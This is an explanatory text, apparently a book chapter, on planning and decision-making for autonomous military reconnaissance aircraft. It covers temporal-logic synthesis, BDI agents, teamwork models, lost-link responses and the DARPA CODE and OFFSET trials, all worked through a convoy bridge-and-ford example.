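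The report has to name the cause to be useful. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) cites several papers that Vasumathi Raman and Hadas Kress-Gazit published between 2011 and 2013 on explaining why a robot specification is impossible to satisfy. One of their aims was a *minimal* explanation, which contains only requirements that contribute to the conflict. All four of the aircraft's requirements contribute, since dropping any one of them makes a flight possible.

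| Requirement dropped | Flight that becomes possible | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the ford | Home from the bridge | 16 km |
| AIRSPACE | Back to ask, then the ford, then straight home | about 7.6 km |
| RESERVE | Back to ask, then the ford, then round the village | about 3.6 km |
| APPROVAL | On to the ford, then round the village | 6 km |

The assumption about the operator is also worth questioning. If the operator may approve the ford in advance, the algorithm can produce a plan in which the aircraft requests approval on the way out, before it loses contact at 05:10. This plan uses no extra range and meets all four requirements. The algorithm can find it without human help, provided someone has included early requests among the possible moves.

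Software can also change the specification. Tumova and colleagues credit Georgios Fainekos with a 2011 method that revises an impossible specification until a plan exists. If "smallest revision" means the fewest dropped requirements, the four rows in the table are equally good. If it means the smallest numerical change, the program would probably cut the reserve by 0.4 km. Neither measure reflects that the airspace closure is a legal limit while the approval rule is only the commander's preference.

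### Ranked requirements

The commander therefore has to say which requirements matter most. Tumova and colleagues describe planners that allow some violation of the requirements and look for the plan with the least violation. They also describe a form of signal temporal logic that gives each part of a formula a weight. With weights, several small gains can together outweigh one serious violation. A strict ranking avoids this by comparing plans on the most important requirement first and using the next one only to break ties.

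This comes closest to the order based on priorities that Winner and colleagues found more useful than a prescribed course. If the airspace closure and the reserve rank highest, followed by the crossing and then approval, the planner drops APPROVAL and the aircraft flies on to the ford. If the commander keeps the same formulas but ranks approval above the crossing, the aircraft goes home.

A ranking also lets the specification include the purpose without assuming it can be achieved. "Report a usable crossing" becomes a goal to meet if possible, ranked below the safety limits, so the aircraft still has a valid plan when both crossings are gone. The guarantee is weaker, because the proof now shows only that no available plan ranks higher. The ranking may be too rigid. Most commanders would accept a reserve of 3.9 km instead of 4 km if the convoy depended on it, but a strict ranking never relaxes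 a higher requirement to meet a lower one.

### When an assumption breaks in flight

The controllers of 2009 usually stopped if the environment violated the assumptions. An aircraft with 23 km of range left can't stand still while someone fixes the specification, as a ground robot can.

One remedy is to keep the specification and update the map. *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2013) handles new obstacles as the robot discovers them, without repeating the logical part of the computation. *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas) also checks and revises the plan as new information arrives. Updating the map works when an aircraft meets an unexpected mast, but not when a destroyed bridge changes what the aircraft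 should do as well as how it can get there.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) goes further, with software that helps a robot recover when an assumption in its specification fails. In the paper's example, a robot plans to drive down an aisle, assuming that an obstacle elsewhere will not move. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, a monitor detects the violation. The software relaxes the assumption to allow the move, then finds that no controller can complete the task. It identifies a new skill that would make the task possible, driving through a walkway, and generates a new controller.

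Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the method on a real robot in a factory-like setting. For the aircraft, the method's main limitation is that the software only suggests the skill, and the autopilot must still be able to perform it. When fog covers the ford, for example, "photograph the ford from below the fog" is a useful suggestion only if the autopilot can already fly that low safely.

The right response also depends on how long the violation lasts. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses a language model to help with repairs, describes earlier methods for temporary and long-lasting violations. One method for temporary violations keeps the safety rules in force until the violation ends. Another tolerates up to a fixed number of violations in a row, as when a camera drops a few frames, if normal periods separate these runs. Long-lasting violations require new assumptions or new skills.

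Sometimes the commander changes the mission during the flight. In *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), the user writes a separate temporal logic formula for the change, and synthesis produces a plan for moving safely from the old mission to the new one. The formula could require the aircraft to finish photographing the bridge before it turns towards the ford.

### Scale and uncertainty

The 2026 survey by Tumova and colleagues describes advances since 2009. Planners can now search a sample of possible routes instead of building the whole product of map and formula, or plan a short distance ahead and repeat. These methods are faster but often give weaker guarantees of finding a plan when one exists. *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, extends GR(1) to integers and real numbers. A builder using this method would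 not have to divide the aircraft's range into 41 steps, which make 3.6 km and 3.9 km indistinguishable.

Perfect sensors are harder to do without. If the aircraft has only a 90 per cent chance of recognising a destroyed bridge, the controller can at best guarantee a probability of success. Human error has the same effect. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, by the makers of the verification tool PRISM, describes joint work with Humphrey that models an aircraft watching roads with an imperfect human operator. The computation is especially heavy when the robot can't fully observe its own situation.

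For wind and currents, a more practical approach is to compute the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still satisfy its specification. Verhagen and colleagues did this for an underwater vehicle so that the crew could compare the limit with the sea that day. Similarly, the aircraft's flight by way of the ford uses 34 km of range and can use up to 36 km without breaking the 4 km reserve, so an operator at 04:55 can accept conditions that raise consumption by up to about 6 per cent.

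Tumova and colleagues still describe applying these techniques to real robots as a challenge. Many of them have shown promising results in simulation or under controlled assumptions, and the strongest guarantees tend to require strong assumptions or a lot of computation.

### What a proof of correctness covers

A correct proof rules out one kind of error, in which the controller violates its specification. This is useful because hand-written code for something like the herding rules would probably contain such errors. Testing is still needed to check whether the sensors and the map match the assumptions. A person also has to judge whether the formula matches what the commander wanted, because the synthesis algorithm cannot determine that.

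Even specialists can write the wrong formula. In one of the survey's examples, a robot must keep off an epoxy floor, but the printed formula contains `¬□epoxy`, which requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some point. The intended version is presumably `□¬epoxy`. This may be only a printing error, but a synthesis program would accept either formula and prove that its controller satisfies it.

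Synthesis has an advantage over a list of branches because the builder states each rule once and the algorithm works out every combination, including ones nobody considered, such as a destroyed bridge, a flooded ford and a new airspace closure on the same morning. But the algorithm can combine only the statements in the specification. If none of them covers a lorry broken down in the ford, the controller treats the blocked ford as open. It then wrongly reports to the convoy commander that the crossing is usable, while still meeting its specification as proved.

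## Building agents that choose new plans when one fails

Before take-off, an algorithm has to compute a generated controller's move for every situation in its specification. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes more of its choices during the flight. It is software that keeps separate records of its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it is committed to. When one plan fails, the agent looks for another in a library that its developers have written.

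"Belief", "desire" and "intention" are labels for data here. A belief can be a single database entry, such as `Bridge1 unusable`.

### Why commitments need their own record

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are separate from beliefs and desires. In his theory, an intention is a partial plan that a person is committed to carrying out. For example, someone who has decided to take the morning train can stop comparing trains and start packing.

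Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain in *BDI Agents* that if software recalculates its best action after every change, it may still be calculating when the situation changes again. If it always finishes what it started, it may be carrying out a plan that can no longer work. An agent that records its commitments can keep to them and reconsider only after a significant change, but it needs a quick way to recognise which changes are significant.

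Their air-traffic system, OASIS, ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent that set the landing order kept to that order until every aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it work out a new order. In 1995 the system was on trial at Sydney airport, running on live radar data alongside normal operations.

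### One cycle at the destroyed bridge

The reconnaissance aircraft's library might contain these two plans, in simplified notation:

```
PLAN  try-bridge
  for   find-crossing
  when  Bridge1 unknown
  do    fly to (0,12); photograph; fly home; report when in range

PLAN  try-ford
  for   find-crossing
  when  Bridge1 unusable, Ford1 unknown, range left >= 26 km
  do    fly to (5,12); photograph; fly home round village;
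        report when in range
```

The 26 km covers 5 km to the ford, 17 km home round the village and 4 km in reserve. At 05:12 the agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It perceives. The camera software classifies the bridge as destroyed and puts this event in a queue.
2. It updates its beliefs, replacing `Bridge1 unknown` with `Bridge1 unusable`.
3. It selects a goal. `find-crossing` is still unmet, so it remains active.
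4. It picks a plan. `try-ford` serves this goal, and its conditions hold because the aircraft has 28 km of range left.
5. It acts, carrying out the first step of the plan by turning towards the ford.
6. It reconsiders, dropping any goal it has achieved and any plan that has become impossible, and then begins the next cycle.

This works only because the builder stored the purpose, `find-crossing`, as the goal instead of the task, `inspect-bridge`.

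`try-ford` resembles the branch "if the bridge is unusable, inspect the ford", but the agent can combine it with other plans. A developer can later add a plan for a ferry without changing the existing plans. Rao and Georgeff consider this one of the method's main advantages.

They also limited the system's reasoning to make it faster. The practical system they describe stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if", because full logical reasoning could take unlimited time. The aircraft can therefore record that the ford is usable, but not that either the ford or the ferry is.

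### When to give up an intention

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned part of Bratman's theory into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. A "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent with a "relativized" commitment can also drop the goal under other stated conditions.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intentions a place of their own in the logic and defined three strategies. If φ is the result that the agent intends, then in simplified form:

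- blind: `INTEND(φ) U BEL(φ)`
- single-minded: `INTEND(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(possible φ))`
- open-minded: `INTEND(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(possible φ))`

U here is a weaker "until" than before, because the agent may keep the intention forever if the condition on the right never becomes true.

Suppose φ is "the aircraft has pictures of a usable bridge". The last column of the table adds a different surprise, in which the operator radios at 05:08 that the convoy isn't coming.

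| Strategy | Bridge found destroyed at 05:12 | Convoy cancelled at 05:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Circles the bridge until the RESERVE rule sends it home at 05:24 | Flies on to the bridge |
| Single-minded | Drops the bridge, inspects the ford, home at 05:34 | Flies on, because the bridge may still be usable |
| Open-minded | Drops the bridge, inspects the ford, home at 05:34 | Turns round, home at 05:16 |

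Single-minded and open-minded agents respond to the destroyed bridge in the same way because the logic requires an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. Once the agent believes that φ is impossible, φ can no longer be one of its goals. The two strategies differ only when φ is still possible but no longer wanted.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. The proof relies on another axiom, that an agent eventually gives up every intention, and on the fact that a blind agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded. At the destroyed bridge, however, the aircraft must either record a false belief that the bridge is usable or break one of the axioms. To conclude that the agent *actually* succeeds, Rao and Georgeff have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often can't meet this condition.

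All three strategies let an agent stop as soon as it believes it has succeeded. If an aircraft mistakes a blurred picture for proof that a ford is usable, it will stop searching, no matter how firmly its builder committed it to the goal.

Single-minded commitment became widely accepted among designers of BDI agents. Its weakness for the convoy is that an operation's purpose can disappear while the task is still possible. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It would turn round if the convoy were cancelled, but it wouldn't compare the bridge and the ford again after every minor change in conditions.

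### From simulated pilots to a small aircraft

Most military BDI agents have flown only in simulation. Lucas and Goss (1999) note in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* that militaries use simulation to help decide what to buy and how to develop their forces. Simulated pilots have to follow realistic tactics, and analysts want to be able to change them easily.

Australian researchers modelled air combat with the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first working BDI systems, and its successor, dMARS. Earlier software had expressed the pilots' reasoning as rules in FORTRAN. Rao and Georgeff, who had worked on the system, reported that replacing these rules with plans cut the time needed to change the tactics from two months to less than a day. This figure measures editing time, not how well the simulated pilots fought. Adding plans quickly is still valuable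 because developers usually discover missing plans only when they run the system.

The largest exercise used Soar, a general architecture for intelligent software in which rules propose, select and carry out operators. An operator is much like a BDI plan, with conditions for starting and stopping, but Soar does not divide its data into beliefs, desires and intentions. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, which could fly most missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft and could accept new orders in flight.

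One reason to build such pilots was the cost of human controllers. According to *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, the standard simulated forces needed human controllers and often behaved poorly even with them. In the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise (STOW 97), TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break, on about 700 flights. Rae Dehncke, who managed the programme for DARPA, and Brooks call STOW 97 the largest training simulation ever to model individual vehicles and aircraft in *Program Management of a Complex Simulation Program*.

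This is good evidence that software pilots can handle many missions at a realistic scale. But a simulator gives them clean information about where things are, which makes it much easier to recognise a destroyed bridge. The count of 700 flights also doesn't measure how often a pilot had to depart from its orders or how often its choice matched the commander's purpose.

JACK, a commercial BDI product from the Melbourne company Agent Oriented Software, brought the method to a real aircraft. In *The automated wingman* (2002), Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues at the company argued that everyone understands terms such as belief and intention. They wanted pilots to be able to direct an uncrewed aircraft in tactical terms during a mission.

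The company tested JACK in the mid-2000s on an Australian Army range north of Melbourne, running it on a handheld computer aboard a 5 kg aircraft called the Avatar. On a 2 km course, JACK used wind readings and aircraft performance data to choose the quickest of several optional waypoints, then directed the autopilot there. FlightGlobal called this a first for civilian uncrewed aircraft and reported the company's broader claim that it was the world's first truly autonomous flight under an intelligent agent. Aviation Week's *Autonomous mini UAV on display after testing* links a test of a similar aircraft that same month to Australia's defence research organisation.

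The flight showed that a BDI agent could fit on a very small aircraft and control it in real wind. People had already chosen the destination and the possible waypoints, so the agent's decision belongs to the first type in Holder's classification, in which the machine works out only its path. The agent did not have to discover that its task had become pointless.

### When nobody tells the rest of the team

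A single agent can drop an impossible goal, but in a team the others may still be working towards it. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* reports that this happened repeatedly in simulated companies of up to eight attack helicopters. Each pilot was a separate Soar agent with hand-written rules for coordinating with the others. These rules were adequate for two or three pilots but failed in ways the developers hadn't expected as the teams and missions grew.

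Tambe's solution draws on the theory of joint intentions, developed by Cohen and Levesque. A team has a joint commitment to a goal if three conditions hold:

1. All members believe that the goal is not yet achieved, and know that the others believe it too.
2. All members want to achieve it, and know this about one another.
3. Until everyone knows that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member must either keep pursuing it or, on privately discovering that it is over, make sure the others know.

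The last condition addresses the failures in the simulation. An agent that finds the goal can no longer be achieved may stop working towards it, but must still tell the team so.

Tambe built this theory into a set of 283 general rules called STEAM, which marks some operators as belonging to the whole team. Before starting a team operator, the leader sends a request and the members confirm it. STEAM also records how the team's success depends on each member's role, so the agents can infer when a loss makes the goal impossible. The table shows five of the nine failures Tambe lists and how STEAM changed the outcome.

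| Failure with hand-written coordination | Outcome with STEAM |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the company behind | The commander makes sure that everyone knows the fight is over |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The company infers that the mission has failed and returns to base |
| The orders gave nobody the job of scouting, so everyone waited | Another part of the company takes over the scouting |
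| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned a needless detour | The pilot tells the others that the detour is unnecessary |
| Everyone ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that the mission was over | Members report their state, and the company infers that it cannot continue |

STEAM fully handled eight of the nine failures in Tambe's test runs and partly handled the other. If a message gets no reply, the leader repeats it, but no number of repeats can make everyone certain on an unreliable radio channel. STEAM teams later took part in about ten simulated military exercises, and expert human pilots judged their performance favourably.

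STEAM compares the burden of sending a message with the likely harm if a teammate lacks the information, because telling everyone everything, though simpler, needs too much communication. Tambe tested this against a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that sent a message only when silence would do serious harm. In six versions of the helicopter attack, with four pilots each, the STEAM and cautious teams completed every mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position.

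In another scenario, with transport helicopters, the reckless team did well with only one or two messages until Tambe made the transports arrive late. Without that delay, additional communication would have seemed unnecessary.

The general rules also saved work. Tambe reused all 283 of them for the transport helicopters without writing any new coordination rules, but only 110 for simulated football. The football agents judged positions too poorly to notice when a teammate had failed, so they couldn't use many of the rules about what to tell the team.

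A joint commitment with the convoy commander would require the reconnaissance aircraft to do something the order leaves out: report that the bridge is destroyed, as well as any good news about the ford, when it returns to radio range. Otherwise, the commander might still believe in the original plan and send vehicles to the bridge. Even with a joint commitment, the aircraft can't report while it is out of range, so real aircraft need other methods to keep working together during such a gap.

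### Forming a goal that was not in the order

The BDI agent at the bridge chose a new plan for a goal it already had. In *goal-driven autonomy*, also called goal reasoning, an agent can adopt a new goal after a surprise. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced the framework with an agent called ARTUE. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent makes a plan and predicts what it should observe at each stage.
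2. It compares these predictions with its observations.
3. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
4. It uses the explanation to decide whether to form a new goal.
5. It decides which of its goals to pursue now, according to their importance.

Suppose the aircraft expects an empty ford but sees a lorry standing in the water. The lorry is still there two minutes later, so the agent explains the discrepancy by assuming the lorry has broken down. It could then form the goal of telling the convoy commander to bring a recovery vehicle. That goal isn't in the order, and the agent wouldn't find it by searching for another crossing, but pursuing it could get the convoy across.

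Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation and found that each of its components contributed to its performance. In 2013 they published a more informative study, which compared three kinds of agent in the same simulation and in an open-source strategy game. The first made one plan and followed it, the second replanned towards its original goal whenever something went wrong, and the third could also change its goal. The third did best, and its most successful behaviour came from responding to things it couldn't observe directly.

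If the aircraft's original goal is "photograph a usable bridge", an agent that plans once flies home after 24 km. An agent that only replans looks for another way to photograph a usable bridge, finds none and also flies home. An agent that reasons about goals can change the goal to "photograph a usable crossing" and complete the 34 km flight. This advantage depends on how the builder wrote the original goal. If it was already `find-crossing`, replanning is enough to take the aircraft to the ford.

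Other researchers have questioned whether an agent needs a separate mechanism for goals. They built a planner that simulates many possible futures, including an opponent's actions, and chooses the action that does best across them. A simulated Navy ship with this planner began to patrol around the cargo ships it was protecting, although nobody had programmed it to, and it changed its apparent goal after unexpected events. Such a planner needs a good model of what can happen and a way to score each outcome. However, an operator can understand and reject an explicit goal, such as "Recovery vehicle needed", more easily than a score.

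ARTUE's new goals came from hand-written rules that described a situation, the goal to adopt and its importance. Someone would therefore have had to write a rule that covered broken-down vehicles. A rule for any blocked crossing would also cover a fallen tree, so general rules can cover events that nobody listed individually, but they can also produce unwanted goals. The same rule might send the aircraft to examine every blocked ford in the river sector, so the commander has to decide which goals the aircraft may adopt without asking.

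### Checking the decisions in the code

An agent that picks its plans in flight is harder to test than one that follows a fixed route. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), the British computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with colleagues, set out their method for checking such an agent's decisions exhaustively. The method separates the decisions from the continuous control of the vehicle so that engineers can analyse each with suitable tools.

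The developer writes the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. A model checker called Agent Java PathFinder then explores every way the program can run, given the events that the developer allows. It checks requirements in temporal logic with added operators for the agent's beliefs and intentions. For the aircraft, one requirement might be:

`□¬(BEL(airspace_closed) ∧ INTEND(fly_over_village))`

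The requirement is that the agent never intends to fly over the village while it believes the airspace is closed. If the program can break this requirement, the checker produces the sequence of events that leads to the violation.

Synthesis generates a controller from a specification, while this method checks a program that people have written. The checker examines the code the agent will run, not a separate model that could differ from it. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes, the check happens before operation and doesn't slow the agent down. Like synthesis, however, it can take a lot of computation.

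The guarantee covers the agent's choices, given its beliefs. If its map doesn't show the closure, the aircraft can fly over the village without breaking the requirement. This is narrower than guaranteeing that the aircraft never enters closed airspace, but developers can establish it without proving anything about the camera, the map or the wind. It also helps investigators by ruling out the possibility that the software had a record of the closure and disregarded it.

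Later work adds probabilities and explanations. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) automatically translates a description of the agent into a model for PRISM, which can calculate the probability of an outcome. The agent can also query this model during operation, before it chooses a plan. At the bridge, it might find that in strong winds it has a 95 per cent chance of getting home by way of the ford with the reserve intact. The commander would still have to set the lowest acceptable probability.

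The 2026 architecture makes a BDI agent responsible for the system's main decisions, partly because developers can verify such an agent. The paper also suggests translating the verified requirements into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them. An officer who reads "the aircraft will eventually believe that it has reached the ford" might notice that this covers only what the aircraft believes, and ask for a second requirement about the quality of the pictures.

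### The agent's intention and the commander's

The plan library covers only what its designers foresaw, even if they wrote the plans in general terms. Suppose the ford is too deep and the library has no plan for crossing any other way. The agent still records `find-crossing` as unmet, so it can report the failure instead of wrongly reporting success. But it can't work out that the convoy could cross on rafts, because none of its plans mentions them.

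The word "intention" can also mislead. In a BDI agent, it means the agent's own commitment to a plan, whereas a commander's intent is the purpose for which someone else gave the order. The single-minded aircraft that flies on to the bridge after the convoy is cancelled keeps its intention, and a model checker could prove that it always will, even though the commander no longer needs the pictures.

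A builder can bring the two closer by storing the commander's purpose as the agent's highest goal and making every plan depend on it. But the agent also needs rules for when that purpose no longer applies. The open-minded aircraft turned round at 05:08 only because someone had linked the message "convoy cancelled" to the goal of finding a crossing.

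## Keeping uncrewed aircraft on task when communications fail

While the radio works, an operator can make up for a poor statement of intent. If the aircraft reports a destroyed bridge and its software has no plan for that, the operator can send it to a ford instead. Once the link fails, the aircraft has only the information already stored on board, and nobody can correct mistakes in it until the link returns.

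Links fail because of distance, hills, weather, broken equipment or jamming, and crews sometimes switch their radios off to avoid detection. The right remedy depends on the cause. Flying closer restores a link lost to distance, and waiting may restore one lost to a storm, but neither helps if the aircraft's radio is broken. Silence alone doesn't reveal the cause, but the aircraft can compare its position with a map of expected radio coverage.

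### Go home, wait, carry on or adapt

Designers can choose from four basic responses to a lost link. The aircraft can fly home, circle and wait (loiter), continue its programmed plan, or change the plan within set limits. The table applies each response to the example, except that jamming now starts at 05:10 and lasts all morning, so the aircraft can't report until it lands. It keeps a reserve of at least 4 km in every case.

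| Response | Flight after 05:10 | Total distance | Back home | What the convoy commander learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | Turns round 2 km short of the bridge | 20 km | 05:20 | Nothing about either crossing |
| Loiter | Circles for 16 minutes, then flies home | 36 km | 05:36 | Nothing about either crossing |
| Continue the plan | Photographs the bridge, then flies home | 24 km | 05:24 | The bridge is destroyed |
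| Adapt within limits | Photographs the bridge and the ford, flies home round the village | 34 km | 05:34 | The bridge is destroyed, and whether the ford looks usable |

An aircraft that flies home when it loses contact is easy to keep safe, because controllers know where it is heading and can clear other traffic from its path. But the builder can't apply this rule to every loss of contact. Even without jamming, the aircraft loses its link 10 km out on every trip to the bridge. It would turn round there, regain contact a moment later and never reach the bridge. The rule has to exempt the gaps that the flight plan predicts.

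Loitering suits short interruptions and needs a time limit. In the table, the aircraft uses up range but sees nothing while it loiters, and the reserve limits the wait to two minutes. If it waits longer, it can no longer inspect both crossings and keep its reserve.

Aircraft of the kind DARPA (2019) describes used to continue the plan by default, reverting to their last programmed mission when operators lost contact. This is also predictable, but it helps only while the plan still makes sense. Only adapting gets the convoy a report on the ford. It also requires the most preparation, because the commander has to supply the purpose, the permitted changes and the limits before the link fails.

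A builder can combine the responses. The aircraft could wait two minutes for the jamming to stop, continue to the bridge, and adapt only if it finds the bridge unusable. That flight covers 36 km.

### Turning back to ask

Without jamming, only distance prevents contact, so the aircraft can turn back from the bridge to ask. Doing so before going on to the ford lengthens the trip from 34 km to 36.4 km. The remaining 3.6 km of range allows it to circle for 3.6 minutes while it waits for an answer, but using all of that time leaves no reserve at landing.

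A required reserve of 3 km shortens the time the aircraft can wait to just over half a minute. That may be enough time for an operator who already knows what the commander wants, but probably not for one who has to call the convoy commander first.

If the aircraft turns back to ask, the convoy commander also learns about the bridge at 05:14, a benefit the range figures leave out. If it goes straight to the ford, it may not regain contact until 05:24, when it has 10 km left to fly. The commander could use those ten minutes to examine other routes. The operator may also have news for the aircraft, for example that another scout has already checked the ford. Permission alone is a weaker reason to turn back, because the commander can give it before take-off.

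To settle the choice in advance, the commander would have had to state:

- whether the aircraft may inspect the ford without asking
- how much range it must keep in reserve
- whether earlier news of the bridge is worth 2.4 km of range
- how long it should wait for an answer, and what it should do if none comes

People can easily forget to specify what the aircraft should do if no answer comes. Silence counts as consent if the aircraft goes on to the ford. But if silence counts as refusal and the aircraft flies home, an operator who leaves the desk for a minute cancels the inspection without knowing it.

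Joey Gagnard's column in The Cipher Brief, *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine by assigning a "framework of authority", while keeping command and full responsibility. Gagnard's reconnaissance example specifies a task, a purpose and a defined area. Those three are not enough for a flight beyond radio range, because asking for instructions, continuing to the ford and flying home would all be defensible under them.

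### How CODE was meant to share the work

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme dealt with lost communication links in teams of uncrewed aircraft. An environment is "denied" when radio links or satellite navigation don't work, often because of jamming. DARPA's *CODE* explains that most US military uncrewed aircraft needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. The programme aimed to develop software for existing aircraft that would let one mission commander supervise a whole team. Its three phases had planned budgets of $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014).

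Aircraft in a team can help one another. DARPA's notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), mentions passing on critical information and helping an aircraft that has trouble navigating. For the convoy, a second aircraft could circle at (0,8), which is 8 km from home, 4 km from the bridge and about 6.4 km from the ford. If the two aircraft can also reach each other over 10 km, the second could relay messages from either crossing, and the first would not need to turn back.

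Sharing information over a weak link requires small messages. The 2015 notice called for message content that adapts to the situation, and DARPA's later announcements mention "low bandwidth" sensing but don't describe the messages. Over a 10-kilobit-per-second link, a 3-megabyte picture of the bridge would take 40 minutes to send, while a 50-byte message with "Bridge1 unusable", a time and a confidence level would take 0.04 seconds. But the receiving aircraft can't check such a message against the picture, so one wrong classification can mislead the whole team.

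Aircraft can also send less data if each one predicts what the others are doing. A patent listed by Sandia National Laboratories, *Systems, methods and computer program products for collaborative agent control*, describes vehicles that continuously simulate their mission on board to reduce the data they exchange. If a second aircraft's simulation predicts that the first will reach the bridge at 05:12, the first could stay silent unless it departs from the plan. This is risky under jamming, because the second aircraft can't tell whether the first is silent because it is following the plan or because it has departed from the plan and can't transmit.

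Another DARPA programme, Distributed Battle Management, worked on choosing which messages to send. Its software sorted messages by importance and tried to relay them through a third party when two users could not communicate directly (C4ISRNET, 2018). The tests lasted 11 days and included seven live flights. Ranking messages also depends on intent. News of the bridge matters most to the convoy commander, while the crew waiting to recover the aircraft would rather know its remaining range.

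CODE's commander could change the plan by drawing and speaking, as DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes. The commander circles some aircraft on the screen and says, "This is Group 1", then circles an area and says, "Group 1 search this area". The system responds as follows:

1. It forms a sub-team from the circled aircraft.
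2. It divides the search among them.
3. It gives their earlier tasks to the remaining aircraft.
4. It displays the new plan and any likely effect on other objectives.
5. It carries out the plan or waits for approval, depending on rules set before the mission.

The third step needs priorities if the remaining aircraft can't do everything. Suppose one aircraft is flying to the bridge and another to the ford, and the commander makes the second a relay. The first can take over the ford because the 34 km flight is within its range. If its range were 30 km, the software would have to drop the ford or cancel the relay, and the words "Group 1 search this area" would give it no basis for choosing.

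### The desert flights

In the second phase, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew modified RQ-23 Tigersharks, small uncrewed aircraft, at China Lake in California. DARPA (2018) said these flights exceeded their objectives for setting up the test infrastructure but reported only "promising progress" towards collaboration. Larger tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

A three-week test series at Yuma in 2018 combined up to six real aircraft with 24 virtual ones. At first, a human commander gave them objectives and supervised them. When communications deteriorated or failed, the aircraft continued without live direction and, in the words of DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), "retained mission plan intent". Satellite navigation was also unavailable for long periods.

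The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the mission team tracked them on a map and activated virtual threats and countermeasures to test the aircraft's response. DARPA reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even without communications or GPS.

These aircraft received intent as objectives, rules on when to wait for approval, and what one Air Force adviser called "play-based tactics". A play is a named, prepared team behaviour that an operator calls up and adjusts with a few settings. "Mission plan intent" is therefore narrower than commander's intent. A team like this could reassign the bridge inspection if one aircraft dropped out, but it would need more than mission plan intent to recognise that the inspection no longer helps the convoy and that the ford might help instead.

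The two Yuma announcements give the numbers of aircraft and the test conditions, but no scores to support the success they claim. They don't report how many objectives the aircraft met, how long they were out of contact, how often an operator intervened, or how the old default would have performed. That default could have been tested against the same simulated threats by having the aircraft revert to their last programmed mission when the link failed. Without that comparison, the flights show that the software could work in real aircraft, but not how much it improved the outcome.

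The virtual aircraft made larger teams possible, though their links could fail only in ways that someone had programmed. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA planned to equip. An aircraft flying ten times as fast as the reconnaissance aircraft in the example covers 20 km instead of 2 km during a two-minute radio gap, so information about teammates becomes outdated much sooner.

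DARPA announced that Naval Air Systems Command would take ownership of CODE when the programme ended in 2019. The command had built a repository of algorithms and a laboratory, and offered to help other services adapt the software. This plan covered the transfer of software and expertise, not the use of CODE in an operational squadron. The Navy has continued to test coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Chomsky describes one such flight, at Point Mugu in California, in *U.S. Navy advances collaborative combat aircraft with AI-enabled autonomous manned-unmanned flight test*, but the test doesn't show that CODE itself is in use.

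### One operator and a swarm

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) worked on much larger teams of small air and ground robots, meant to support ground forces in cities. At its sixth and last field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in 2021, two contractors together had more than 300 robots. According to DARPA (2021), swarm commanders tasked the robots with "swarm tactics" and could do this through virtual reality headsets, sketch tablets or mobile phones.

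In C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, Raytheon reports that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones, and Northrop Grumman reports that one user controlled 174 platforms. Northrop also says it kept its swarm going for up to 3.5 hours and detected about 600 "artifacts" (objects and pieces of information DARPA created for the exercise) in roughly 20 minutes.

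These are impressive numbers for one operator. But the number of detections isn't enough to judge how thorough a search was without knowing how many objects there were and how many detections were false. How many robots one person can control also depends on how often the robots need help. An operator who spends one minute on each of 174 robots needs almost three hours to attend to them all.

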